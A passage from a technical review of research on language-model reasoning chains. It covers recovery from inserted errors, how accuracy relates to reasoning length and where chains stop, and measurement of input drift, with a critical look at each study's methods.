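Von Recum and colleagues counted a model as robust on a problem if at least five of the eight continuations were right. Most models were robust on nearly all problems. Early changes tended to do more harm than late ones, although the paper shows this only in charts.

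The model's ability mattered more. In one test, a different model took over after the change, which came 30% of the way through the chain. QwQ-32B was robust on 97% of the problems that the smallest model had started, while the smallest model was robust on 67% of those that QwQ-32B had started. Repeated errors did little harm to the strongest models. QwQ-32B solved 99.8% of the logic problems after one wrong step and 99.1% after five wrong steps separated by paragraphs of its own reasoning, while the smallest model's accuracy fell from 63.4% to 45.6%. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) also found that inserted arithmetic errors hurt small models most, with an average loss of 18% across all models.

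Early changes may do more harm than late ones for reasons that have little to do with errors. A model that restarts at 10% of its chain has to write nearly the whole solution again and may fail for reasons unrelated to the change, while one that restarts at 90% has usually completed most of the solution. Von Recum and colleagues used only problems that every model had solved, so a second attempt could go worse than the first but hardly better. They also found that models were similarly robust to misleading and harmless changes, which suggests that restarting may cause much of the loss. Letting models continue from the same points without any change would test this.

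### How models recover, and what it costs

Reasoning models often begin a recovery with an expression of doubt such as "wait" or "let me check". Von Recum and colleagues used a language model to identify such expressions and found them in 15.3% of sentences in undisturbed chains. The share rose sharply after a change to the chain and returned to normal within about five sentences. It was slightly higher in chains that went on to reach the right answer.

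Paraphrasing had the opposite effect. Only 6.8% of the paraphrased sentences expressed doubt, and the models continued in the same confident style, expressing doubt in 7.6% of their own sentences. Paraphrasing also lowered accuracy more consistently than any other change, and early paraphrasing shortened four models' chains by about 60%. Von Recum and colleagues conclude that doubt helps models recover. However, some paraphrases may have lost part of the argument, since GPT-5.1 judged only 93% of those in mathematics and 92% of those in logic equivalent to the original.

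A more direct test was to add "Wait" immediately after each change to the logic problems. This helped most when the change introduced an unrelated topic. The share of problems on which models were robust then rose by 20.5 percentage points when the change came 10% of the way through the chain, and by 6.7 points when it came 90% of the way through. After a wrong step, the gain was less than one point at every position. The models had little room to improve after wrong steps, and they often express doubt without prompting.

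Recovery makes chains longer. Inserting a wrong step increased chain length by 9% to 32% in all but one of the models, and inserting a paragraph from Wikipedia increased it by at least 53%. The exception, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, wrote chains about five times as long after a wrong step, but it did the same after a correct step, so recovery from errors cannot be the main reason for the increase.

The average added length after a wrong step rose from 41% when the step came 10% of the way through the chain to 68% when it came 90% of the way through. But Phi-4-reasoning-plus accounts for about three quarters of the overall average, so these figures don't establish that late recovery generally adds more length.

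### Task difficulty matters more than position

Jia and Mu also found that early errors do more harm, this time in a model without reasoning training. Across all their tasks, errors made Gemma-2-9B-IT's answer wrong in 33.5% of cases when they came a quarter of the way through the chain, 27.4% at the middle and 22.5% at three quarters.

Part of this decline comes from the number of steps left. The answer was wrong in 19.7% of cases when one or two steps remained and in 41.0% when nine or more did. When Jia and Mu looked only at errors with three or four steps remaining, the answer was wrong after 29.4% of early errors, 23.1% of middle ones and 30.6% of late ones, so the steady decline disappeared. This comparison is also distorted, because the late errors in it came from shorter chains, many of them on hard puzzles.

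The rate of wrong answers varied much more between tasks than the 11-point gap between early and late errors. Changing a number led to a wrong answer in 64.5% of cases on the multistep arithmetic in BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult puzzles. That is about 16 times the rate on GSM8K. Even among exam questions with the same multiple-choice format, the rate across 29 subjects ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in global facts.

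Jia and Mu attribute 98.8% of the variation that their statistical model explains to difficulty. That figure compares difficulty with the type of error, not with position, so the raw gaps are better evidence of how much more difficulty matters than position.

The type of model also made a large difference. On the hard puzzles, errors led to wrong answers in 65.5% of cases for Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 16.8% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model. But Jia and Mu altered the solution that the reasoning model writes after its thinking, not the thinking itself. If the thinking was still in the context, the model could have found the correct working there.

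Having more steps left after the inserted error reduced the damage in Zhang and colleagues' experiment but was associated with greater damage in Jia and Mu's. These findings can both be true because the model may either correct the error or build on it at each further step. Jia and Mu also pooled chains of different lengths, and those with many steps left probably came from harder questions.

### The line that states the answer

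In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) suggests why the end of a chain can appear so important. Worked solutions in GSM8K usually end with a line such as "The answer is 24". Corrupting the end of the chain also changes this line, and a model may simply copy the wrong answer from it.

Garcia gave Qwen2.5-3B finished reasoning chains with errors in the first, middle or last third and asked it for the answer. He then repeated the test after replacing the answer line with a neutral sentence.

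| Part with errors | Accuracy with the answer line | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 96% |
| First third | 98% | 94% |
| Middle third | 97% | 90% |
| Last third | 21% | 92% |

Corrupting the last third of the chain lowered the score by 76 points with the answer line and by 4 points without it. Without the answer line, errors in the middle lowered the score the most, but only by 6 points.

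The answer line also mattered more than the reasoning when the two disagreed. Qwen2.5-3B gave the correct answer 95% of the time when incorrect reasoning ended with a correct answer line, but 40% when correct reasoning ended with an incorrect one. The line had to be near the end to have this effect. Qwen2.5-7B followed a wrong answer 59% of the time when that answer was at the end of the chain, but 2% when it was in a header before the question.

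The beginning could matter most in chains without an answer line. Garcia wrote 60 problems whose solutions first identify the relevant quantities, then calculate with them, and never restate the answer. Phi-3-mini got 80% right with intact chains, 3% with errors in the first third, 72% with errors in the middle third and 70% with errors in the last third. The problems made this result likely, because everything after the first third depended on the quantities identified there. The results show that how much an error lowers accuracy depends on where the needed information is, but not that the beginning matters most in general.

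Larger models tend to follow the answer line less often, although the decline is not equally fast in every family. When correct reasoning ended with a wrong answer line, Qwen2.5-7B followed the line every time in one version of the test. Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, followed it 30% of the time and Qwen2.5-32B only 1%. But the newer Qwen3-14B followed it 48% of the time, and Garcia tested only one model as large as 32 billion parameters.

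This probably explains much of the late-stage fragility that Zhang and colleagues report. They altered the last step of short GSM8K solutions, which usually contains the answer, and used a model of a size that Garcia found easily misled. Qwen2.5-7B got 44% right after an error in the last of four steps, close to the 41% it scored in Garcia's header experiment when the wrong answer came at the end. The similarity may be a coincidence, since the model was continuing a chain in one experiment and reading a finished one in the other.

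### How the results fit together

The experiments differ in so many ways that their results need not contradict each other.

| Experiment | Models | Chains | What the model does after the error | Where errors do most harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | One 7B model without reasoning training | 2 to 4 steps | Continues | Late |
| Von Recum and colleagues | Nine reasoning models | Long | Continues | Early |
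| Jia and Mu | Mainly a 9B model without reasoning training | 3 steps or more | Continues | Early |
| Garcia, with an answer line | Mainly small models | 4 steps or more | Reads the finished chain | Late |
| Garcia, without an answer line | Phi-3-mini | Specially written | Reads the finished chain | Early |

Chain length probably makes the largest difference. The last step of a four-step chain is the answer, while a point 90% of the way through a 469-step chain still has about 47 steps after it. If a model has a 10% chance of repairing an error at each step, it will repair more than 99% of errors within 47 steps. An error in the last few steps of a long chain may still do great damage, but von Recum and colleagues did not test errors that late.

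The amount of correct information in the context may also explain why late errors do less harm in long chains. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (Yee, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4 recovered most often when the altered number had appeared correctly earlier in the text, less often when the error was in the first appearance of a calculated number, and least often when the wrong number appeared twice. By 90% of the way through a long chain, a model has often written the important results several times, so one wrong statement conflicts with a lot of correct text. In a short chain, the result of the final sum may appear nowhere else.

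This may also help explain why models in Liao and colleagues' experiment often failed to recover from the altered first step, since there was no earlier correct working to contradict the wrong number.

The two sets of figures from Zhang and colleagues cannot both describe the same experiment, and one shows almost no effect of position. It is also unclear why, in Jia and Mu's data, errors in the middle of the chain did the least harm when three or four steps remained.

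It is also uncertain whether an error's position matters apart from the number of steps that follow it. Moving an error later in a given chain always leaves fewer steps after it. Comparing chains of different lengths avoids this, but the longer chains usually belong to harder problems. Researchers could separate the two effects by inserting errors at different points and letting the model write the same amount after each, but none of these experiments did so.

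### Whether models correct their own errors

Inserted errors differ from the ones models make. Another model or a simple program writes them, so they may be out of place in the chain the model has to continue. They may also be unusually large. Yee and colleagues found that GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 all recovered more often when a number was too high by 101 than by 1. Jia and Mu found almost no effect of size, but they mostly compared adding one to a number with roughly doubling it.

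In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) tested whether a model's ability to overcome an error depends on who seems to have made it. He put identical errors in either the user's message or the model's own reply, and compared how often 14 models without reasoning training reached the right answer. On average, accuracy was 64.5% lower when the error was in the model's reply. At that rate, a model that overcame 80% of the errors in a user's message would overcome about 28% of the same errors in its own text.

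Adding "Wait" after the error removed 89.3% of this gap, so the models could often correct errors they would otherwise have left in place. Tsui traces the gap to training data. In five ordinary fine-tuning datasets, the typical example contained no words such as "wait" or "however", whereas in two large datasets written by reasoning models, it contained 30 in one and 170 in the other. This fits von Recum and colleagues' finding that "Wait" added little for reasoning models after a wrong step.

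However, an error in the user's message also comes before a new reply, which gives the model a fresh start. Tsui's design cannot separate the effect of this fresh start from the effect of who made the error. Moving an error into the user's message also helped much less when the models had made the error naturally and failed to correct it. They caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of these errors after the move, and may not have known the right answer in the remaining cases.

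*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) also found that four models without reasoning training were poor at noticing their errors as they wrote. Inserting a statement of uncertainty as a percentage steered them away from wrong paths. But even when the location of the error was known, the models solved fewer than 40% of the problems.

Reasoning models also recover from inserted errors more easily than from their own. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) inserted an arithmetic error such as "3 + 4 = 6" at the start of the thinking and let the model continue. In one example, the thinking ended with 20 dollars, but the reply to the user gave the correct answer of 18 dollars without mentioning the change. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) uses a similar design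 but inserts unhelpful thoughts.

Phan and colleagues found that such silent recoveries were common in the three DeepSeek-R1 models they tested. On GSM8K, these models gave a right answer after wrong thinking in 55% to 78% of all cases, and they openly corrected the error in fewer than 6%. Qwen3-4B corrected the error in its thinking more often, in 42.7% of cases on GSM8K and 81.9% on MATH500. To check whether the models were just solving the problem again from the question, Phan and colleagues hid the question, and silent recoveries still occurred.

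Models rarely recovered silently when their own thinking was wrong. On GSM8K, they did so in at most 1.9% of all cases, though this figure understates recovery because most of the natural chains were correct. For the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, 17.5% of chains had wrong thinking, and about one in nine of those still led to a right answer. That is still far below the rate for inserted errors. The comparison is uneven, however, because models mostly produce wrong thinking on problems they find hard, while Phan and colleagues inserted errors into every problem.

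Recovery from natural errors varies by task. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) examined chains with at least one detected failure. On tasks that reward step-by-step calculation, reasoning models still reached the right answer two to three times as often as models without reasoning training. On LogiQA2, a set of logic questions, they reached it less often than those models. Among chains with a failure, accuracy was 39 points higher when the model corrected itself, although those problems may have been easier.

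Most of the insertion experiments have a further bias towards recovery because they start from problems the model has already solved. Jia and Mu kept 7,691 of 11,390 chains on this basis, and von Recum and colleagues kept only problems that all nine models had solved. This ensures that a failure isn't simply due to a problem the model can't solve, but it excludes the problems on which models make most of their own errors. The recovery rates are therefore probably higher than they would be in ordinary use. The comparison between positions could be more reliable, but only if inserted errors differ from natural ones by about the same amount early and late in a chain, which these experiments did not test.

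## How accuracy changes with the length of reasoning

Researchers can study long reasoning without judging individual steps by plotting a model's accuracy against the number of tokens it writes. In many of these curves, accuracy peaks at a short or medium length and then falls. Whether the fall is evidence that late steps are unreliable depends on why some chains were longer than others. The questions may have been harder, the model may have run into trouble, or an experimenter may have made it continue.

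### Answers to different questions

In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) had DeepSeek-R1 multiply pairs of whole numbers. They collected six reasoning chains for each pair and sorted them by length. The model always succeeded with numbers of up to six digits and almost always failed with numbers of more than twelve, however long it reasoned. With 7 to 11 digits, accuracy rose with length, peaked and then fell considerably. On three sets of mathematics problems, correct chains were much shorter on average than incorrect ones. Marjanović and colleagues later ran a preliminary check on two other reasoning models, Qwen3 and gpt-oss. Both also seemed to have a length at which accuracy was highest, although gpt-oss's reasoning follows a very different pattern from DeepSeek-R1's.

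Much of the change in accuracy with length may occur because models write longer chains for harder problems. In *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025) sorted competition problems into thirds by how often a model solved them. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B wrote about 5,300 tokens per problem in the easiest third, 13,300 in the middle third and 15,700 in the hardest.

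Token limits make accuracy fall more steeply as chains get longer. *TrimR* (2025) reports that one model's accuracy dropped from 80–90% in short chains to 0% in the longest ones, but the model often got stuck repeating itself until it reached the limit of 32,000 tokens. A chain that reaches the limit usually contains no final answer, so it counts as wrong even if its earlier steps were correct. The effect is probably larger in *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (Su, Healey and colleagues, 2025), which allowed only 8,000 tokens. Wrong answers to MATH problems in that study averaged more than 6,000 tokens, which suggests that many of them never finished.

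In one test, Marjanović and colleagues controlled for problem difficulty by comparing repeated attempts at the same problem. They had DeepSeek-R1 solve each of 30 AIME problems 50 times and plotted accuracy against reasoning length separately for each problem. On several problems, accuracy peaked at a medium length, as did the average over all 30.

### Several answers to the same question

Hassid and colleagues ran the largest comparison of this kind. They had four open reasoning models answer each question 20 times, then compared the shortest, the longest and a random chain. They left out chains that had not finished within 32,768 tokens, so the limit cannot explain the results. The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics competitions with 30 problems each.

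| Model | Shortest chain | Random chain | Longest chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B | 63.4% | 47.7% | 28.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 60.0% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 71.1% | 68.9% | 56.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 83.3% | 78.2% | 58.9% |

The shortest chain beat a random one by 2.2 to 15.7 points, and the longest trailed a random one by 12.2 to 19.3. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions with four answer options, the longest chain trailed by 5.4 to 13.1 points. The longest chain did worse than a random one for every model on every test, but the shortest did worse in only 4 of the 16 comparisons. QwQ-32B, for example, solved 66.7% of the AIME 2025 problems with its shortest chains and 72.3% with random ones.

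Su and colleagues found a similar pattern with two much smaller models, which answered each question ten times. The shortest answers were the most accurate in one of four tests, the second shortest in two and the fourth shortest in one. Very short answers therefore sometimes left out necessary work.

Su and colleagues also report that the longest answer was wrong and the second longest right on about 5% of questions for one model and 10% for the other. They take this as a sign that extra reasoning spoiled a correct answer. But the two answers are separate attempts, so the longer one is not a continuation of the shorter one. If each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong regardless of its length, the longest will be wrong and the second longest right on 0.1 × 0.9 = 9% of questions.

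The advantage of short chains shrinks on hard questions. In the easiest third of the mathematics problems, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B wrote 4,900 tokens on average when it was right and 13,700 when it was wrong. In the hardest third, the averages were 14,400 and 15,800. On the hardest third of GPQA, correct chains were slightly longer than wrong ones for three of the four models and equally long for the fourth, which contradicts Hassid and colleagues' general claim that shorter is better. *To Think or Not to Think* found that on questions a model solves only some of the time, accuracy peaked at or slightly below the average length of the correct answers and fell for shorter or longer chains.

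### Long because it went wrong

Even these comparisons cannot show whether length causes the errors. Marjanović and colleagues suggest two ways a long chain can end in a wrong answer. The model may take a wrong approach early and keep trying until it gives up, in which case the early mistake makes the chain long. Or it may find the right answer, wrongly reject it while checking, and settle on another. The extra reasoning causes the error only in this second case.

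Comparing the accuracy of short and long chains can be misleading. Suppose a model attempts one question 100 times. In 80 attempts it goes straight to the right answer in 5,000 tokens. In the other 20 it hits a dead end, starts again and finishes after 10,000 tokens, and half of these attempts succeed. The short chains are then 100% accurate and the long ones 50%, but ten of the long attempts succeeded only because the model kept going. Stopping every attempt at 5,000 tokens would cut accuracy from 90% to about 80%.

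Von Recum and colleagues' insertion experiments showed that mistakes make chains longer. Hassid and colleagues counted words that often mark a change of direction, such as "wait" and "alternatively". In mathematics, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B averaged 95 of these words in correct chains and 352 in wrong ones. The wrong chains had one every 63 tokens, compared with one every 117 in correct chains, so length alone does not explain the difference. DeepSeek-R1-0528 also used more of these words in its wrong chains, but they were slightly further apart than in its correct ones.

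Hassid and colleagues used training to test more directly whether the length of reasoning affects accuracy. They generated ten chains for each of 1,000 questions with QwQ-32B, then trained copies of Qwen-2.5-32B on the shortest, the longest or a random chain for each question. The copy trained on short chains scored 57.9% in mathematics, compared with 56.3% for random chains and 56.0% for long ones. The gain is small, and training changed the length of the copies' own chains by only a few percent. The short training chains probably also contained more right answers, which could have raised the score regardless of their length.

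### Cutting chains short

A chain may be long because the model had trouble with the question. Experimenters can rule out this explanation by setting the length themselves. The simplest way is to cut off a finished chain at some point and make the model answer immediately. Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, did this at every 10% of the chain for three Qwen3 models and two gpt-oss models. They used questions from GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 exam questions with up to ten options each.

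The provisional answers became more accurate as the chains went on. On GPQA, the five models got 31–42% right with no reasoning and 49–73% with the full chain. On MMLU-Pro, they went from 40–50% to 61–79%. Accuracy rose fastest after the first 60% of the chain. In the same data, shorter chains were associated with higher accuracy. Both can be true because harder questions can lead to longer chains, even when the model's answer keeps improving to the end of the chain.

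One model, Qwen3-8B, did become less accurate in the last tenth of its chains, but because of its formatting rather than its reasoning. In 27% of its chains, it wrote a command that draws a box around the answer. This made it more likely to choose option A when it then had to answer with a single letter.

Ballon and colleagues also checked whether the chain's content caused the improvement. They replaced each chain with other text of equal length and compared the resulting accuracy with the model's accuracy without any reasoning.

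| Text before the answer | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| The model's own chain | +18.1 to +33.1 points |
| The same chain with its tokens shuffled | +0.3 to +10.8 points |
| Random tokens | −3.9 to +4.2 points |
| A chain for another question | −18.4 to +3.0 points |

Random text as long as a full chain reduced accuracy only a little, so length by itself was not a serious problem for a one-letter answer. Reasoning about the wrong question could reduce accuracy a lot. This resembles the earlier finding that similar problems in the context confuse models more than unrelated text does.

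#### Answers that get worse

Ballon and colleagues compared models' answers without reasoning to their answers after the full chain, and found that 7–11% of GPQA questions and 4–5% of MMLU-Pro questions went from right to wrong. They suggest that long reasoning occasionally leads models to wrong answers on harder questions.

Lucky first guesses could explain most of these losses. Suppose that whenever a model ends up wrong, its first answer was a random guess. GPQA questions have four options, so a quarter of those guesses would have been right. The models ended up wrong on 27–51% of GPQA questions, so guessing alone would produce losses of about 7–13%. On MMLU-Pro, with ten options, guessing would produce losses of 2–4%, a little less than Ballon and colleagues found. The higher loss rate on GPQA may therefore reflect its fewer options more than its difficulty.

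More worryingly, the models assigned higher probabilities to their provisional answers as the chains went on, whether the answers were right or wrong. The gap in confidence between right and wrong answers stayed about the same on GPQA and shrank for most models on MMLU-Pro. High confidence is therefore no better a sign that an answer is right late in a chain than at the start.

Wrong chains also became harder to correct the further they had run. Ballon and colleagues took chains that had led one model to a wrong provisional answer and let another, usually stronger, model continue them. On GPQA, the second model reached the right answer in 43–68% of cases when the switch came 20% of the way through the chain, and in 26–50% when it came at 80%. It also repeated the first model's wrong answer more often after a late switch. Part of this difference comes from selection, since a question that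 a model still gets wrong at 80% is probably harder than average. Von Recum and colleagues found that late changes did less harm, but the chains they changed usually held a lot of correct work by that stage, so the two results are compatible.

On easy problems, the last part of a chain often adds nothing. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 1,388 tokens per GSM8K problem, and Marjanović and colleagues used a token limit to nearly halve that with little loss of accuracy. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) reports that for many problems a model needs only a third of its tokens to reach the right answer, but that it may benefit from more tokens on others.

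### Making models reason for longer

Lengthening a chain is harder than cutting one, because the model has to write something it would not otherwise have written. In *Does Thinking More always Help?*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) lengthened the chains of three small reasoning models by replacing the end-of-thinking marker with "Wait" whenever a model produced it. As the chains grew, accuracy rose and then fell for all three models on GSM8K, MATH-500 and AIME problems. In one test, it rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as the average chain grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3% at about 16,000 tokens.

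Their curves combine two interventions. The points below a model's natural length come from cutting chains short, and those above it come from adding "Wait". *It's Not That Simple* examined the same method and concluded that most of the apparent benefit of longer reasoning comes from the cutting. Adding "Wait" sometimes helped and sometimes hurt, and on most problems the models repeated their earlier answers.

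Ghosal and colleagues explain the rise and fall by a growing spread of answers. In their simplified model, both the answers and the reward follow bell curves, and the expected reward is proportional to

(1/√s) × exp(−d²/(2s)),

where d is the distance between the centres of the two curves and s is the sum of their variances. The reward is highest when s = d². If a model's typical answer is off target, more spread at first brings some answers closer, and later scatters them too widely. If its typical answer is on target, more spread can only hurt.

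They did find that the smallest model's answers became more varied with each "Wait", but the formula fits mathematics poorly because an answer close to the right number is still wrong. The small model's typical answer to a GSM8K problem is also usually right already, so the formula predicts that accuracy will decline from the start on most problems. The initial rise would have to come from large gains on the rest.

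The two-state formula for recovery offers a simpler explanation for the fall. Suppose that each "Wait" makes a model abandon 3% of its right answers and repair 7% of its wrong ones. Accuracy then moves towards 7/(3 + 7) = 70% from wherever it starts. A model that begins at 87% would be at about 72% after 20 rounds, even though both rates stay the same throughout. Its accuracy falls because it starts with many more right answers to abandon than wrong ones to repair.

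#### Requesting more reasoning

A gentler method is to ask for more reasoning and let the model decide when to stop. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, tested nine reasoning models this way, though requesting different amounts of reasoning changed the actual length only modestly. They also collected five answers to each question without requesting a particular amount, and ranked them by length. They found no harm from longer reasoning on standard arithmetic tests, including GSM8K, and then looked for tasks on which it does harm. The decline that Ghosal and colleagues found on GSM8K therefore probably comes from forcing small models to continue after they have finished.

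One task from Gema and colleagues says that someone has an apple and an orange, adds irrelevant probability statements, and asks how many fruits the person has. The answer is always 2. Claude Opus 4 got nearly 100% right without reasoning and 85–90% with long reasoning, both when the researchers requested a reasoning length and when they requested none and ranked the answers by length. With five irrelevant statements and no requested length, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% in its shortest answers to 30% in its longest, but there was no similar drop when the researchers requested more reasoning. On logic puzzles, all the models did worse in their longer answers when no length was requested, while the results for requested lengths were mixed.

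Gema and colleagues suggest that an explicit budget may discourage unfocused exploration. A selection effect is at least as plausible an explanation. An answer to the fruit question may be long because the irrelevant statements distracted the model, and requesting a particular length does not select for those answers. However, the requests changed length so little that the comparison may have missed a real effect.

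The decline for Claude Opus 4 is better evidence that longer reasoning lowers accuracy, since it also appeared when the experimenters set the length. But the harm came from the content of the extra reasoning, which often included the simple answer and then returned to the irrelevant material. In another test, Claude Opus 4 predicted students' grades from their habits. With more reasoning, it relied less on study time, the best predictor, and more on sleep and stress. Giving it examples of other students' grades largely corrected this.

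Some long chains go wrong at the start, because of how the model first reads the question. Gema and colleagues disguised trivial counting questions as famous puzzles such as the birthday paradox, and the models tried to apply the known solution. OpenAI's o3 did better when more irrelevant statements made the puzzle harder to recognise. Judging these chains by token count would wrongly place the error at the end.

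*Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) offers some further evidence that longer reasoning does not lower accuracy on every kind of question. It tested models at five assigned lengths of reasoning. On 14 control questions with well-defined answers, such as arithmetic, accuracy stayed near 82% at every length. On the other questions, accuracy clearly fell with length for three Qwen models, the decline was uncertain for GPT-4o and Claude, and accuracy rose for Phi-3.5. Fourteen questions are few, but if longer reasoning lowered accuracy in general, it should have done so on the control questions too.

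The measure of success also matters, because a curve that shows only accuracy can hide a rise in hallucinations. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) compared models with reasoning switched on and off. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, reasoning raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy from 12.6% to 22.4%, but it also raised the share of hallucinated answers from 29.1% to 48.1%, presumably because the model declined to answer less often. For GPT-5 on the same questions, accuracy rose from 20.1% to 41.4% and hallucinations fell from 24.5% to 14.9%.

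These experiments used models from 2025 or earlier. Newer models may handle irrelevant material better, and companies may have trained them to stop sooner.

### Stopping at the first right answer

In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) make the strongest claim about the harm of continuing to reason after reaching the right answer. They cut each chain at every line break, made the model answer from each partial chain, and found the first point at which it answered correctly. They then calculated what accuracy would have been if the model had always stopped there.

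| Model | Test | Full chain | Stopped at first right answer | Average lines, full and stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | GPQA | 55.8% | 77.9% | 126 and 29 |
| Qwen3 | AIME 2025 | 58.3% | 91.7% | 373 and 30 |
| InternS1 | GPQA | 64.4% | 84.7% | 177 and 31 |
| InternS1 | AIME 2025 | 38.9% | 72.2% | 514 and 145 |

Caldarella and colleagues conclude that models often reach a right answer, then keep reasoning and abandon it. Their stopping rule uses the answer key to count a chain as correct if any of its provisional answers is right. The comparison with the full chain is therefore unfair, because the rule can never score lower. They acknowledge that nobody could use the rule in practice, since it requires the answer key.

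The rule would show a gain in accuracy even for a model that learned nothing from reasoning. Suppose a model guesses independently among four options at ten points in a chain. The chance that at least one guess is right is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or 94%. Under the rule, stopping at the right moment would therefore appear to raise accuracy from 25% to 94%, although every guess was equally likely to be right.

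Provisional answers at neighbouring points usually agree, so 126 lines amount to far fewer than 126 independent guesses. Qwen3 ended with a wrong answer on 44.2% of GPQA questions, and on half of those it had given the right answer at some earlier point. Just two or three independent random guesses among four options would include the right one about that often, since 1 − 0.75² is 44% and 1 − 0.75³ is 58%.

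Caldarella and colleagues reply that guessing should cause more trouble in multiple-choice questions than in free-form ones, but they found the reverse. Of the questions they solved at some point, the models lost the right answer on 11% of the multiple-choice ones and 24% of the free-form ones. This is a reasonable argument that guessing isn't the whole explanation. But the two groups contain different questions, and the free-form ones may have been harder.

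The AIME results are harder to dismiss because the answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a blind guess would almost never be right. Both models gave the right answer at some point but ended with a wrong one on a third of the problems. However, AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, and all of Qwen3's percentages are multiples of 1/12, so the results may rest on even fewer. A model can also write down the right number as one of several candidates before it has any reason to prefer it. If it stopped there, it would be right only by luck, and the later reasoning would be an attempt to find a reason to prefer that number.

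Models sometimes abandon answers they had good reason to give. Caldarella and colleagues had another model classify 4,842 such cases from five models that reason about images. Most involved misreading the image or faulty logic, and arithmetic errors were not the most common cause for any model on any test. In one case, a model correctly counted six missing bricks, then wrote that two were missing on the right side and changed its answer to five. In another, a model correctly gave an angle as 65 degrees, then made a calculation error and changed it to 61.

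They also report that 100 steps after the model first gives the right answer, the chance that its answer is still right has fallen to about 20%. This figure can include only chains that continue for that long. In many of them, the model was probably still far from a solution when it first gave the right answer.

A stopping rule that doesn't use the answer key gives a fairer comparison. Caldarella and colleagues stopped each chain once the provisional answer had stayed the same for a set number of steps. Requiring two unchanged steps shortened the average chain from 17.2 lines to 5.1 and lowered accuracy from 66.5% to 63.2%. Requiring five gave 8.9 lines and 64.3%. Continuing past the stopping point therefore corrected more answers than it spoiled, but the net gain was small for the added length.

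### What this means for late steps

Accuracy rises over a stretch of a chain only if the model gains more right answers there than it loses. If 70% of provisional answers are right and the model loses one in 20 of those, accuracy drops by 3.5 points, so the model must correct more than 11.7% of the wrong answers for accuracy to rise overall. Apart from Qwen3-8B's formatting problem, the models tested by Ballon and colleagues gained more right answers than they lost in the later parts of their chains. Late reasoning is therefore not mostly harmful on such questions, at least up to the point where a model stops on its own.

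Where a model stops also makes the last part of the chain look better. A model normally stops after it has reached and written down an answer, so the final tenth of a chain is likely to contain the conclusion. This may explain some of the steep gain after the 60% mark. Garcia's experiments with answer lines showed that models readily copy a conclusion already in their context.

Accuracy can improve with longer reasoning even if the per-step error rate rises, provided the model repairs enough of its mistakes. Length-accuracy curves can therefore help someone decide whether further reasoning is worthwhile, but measuring the error rate of late steps requires experiments that check the steps themselves.

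## Whether later steps lose touch with the question or the image

A chain can also go wrong through input drift, where later steps depend less on the question, image or instructions the model was given. For example, a chain about a geometry diagram may start from the angles in the picture and end by relying only on its own earlier sentences about them. A long context may be one cause of input drift, but it can also harm reasoning without causing drift.

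Researchers have two ways to measure how much later steps depend on the question or image. They can use the model's internal computations to calculate how strongly each new token depends on the input, or they can remove the input partway through a chain and check whether the answer changes. The first method tracks this dependence from step to step, but a decline may be harmless. The second shows whether the answer still depends on the input, but not whether using the input more would improve the answer.

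### Links to the question

When a transformer produces a token, it gives every earlier token an attention weight, and these weights add up to 1. A large weight doesn't guarantee that a token affects the output. Saliency deals with this by multiplying each weight by a gradient, which measures how much the prediction would change if the weight changed slightly. In *Reasoning Fails Where Step Flow Breaks*, the influence of an earlier token k on token t in a given layer is

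I(t ← k) = average over heads of |A(t,k) × ∂L(t)/∂A(t,k)|,

where A is the attention weight, L is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to token t, and heads are the parallel attention units in a layer. The researchers rescale the scores so that they add up to 1 for each token, then average them over all the tokens in each pair of steps. This gives a map of how strongly each step depends on each earlier one.

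In the lower layers, wrong chains draw mostly on the current step and its neighbours. In the upper layers, the summaries that the model writes after its thinking draw on several earlier steps in right chains, but mainly on their own text and the last few steps in wrong ones. The researchers call this "deep decay", but the decay runs from lower layers to upper ones, not from early steps to late ones. Their maps compare right chains with wrong ones and don't show that the link to the question weakens as a chain goes on.

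Wrong chains are usually longer than right ones, which could explain part of the weaker link. If every token had equal influence, a 100-token question would have 10% of the total influence in a 1,000-token context and 1% in a 10,000-token context. But a longer context would also reduce the current step's share, so length cannot explain why wrong chains concentrate on that step.

To test whether weak links cause errors, the researchers built a repair called StepFlow, which changes the model's computation as it writes. In the lowest quarter of the layers, StepFlow raises attention to earlier context, such as the question during thinking or the thinking during the summary, whenever that attention falls below a minimum. In the top quarter, it adds a little of the previous step's internal state at the start of each new step.

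The StepFlow repair raised accuracy in all 36 combinations of six model settings and six tests, by 0.3 to 11.8 percentage points. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B made the largest gain, from 54.9% to 66.7% on AIME 2025, but it improved by only 1.9 points on AIME 2024. StepFlow needs about 35% more computation. Using the same amount of computation for longer reasoning instead raised this model's average on the two exams from 63.8% to 65.0%, while StepFlow raised it to 70.6%.

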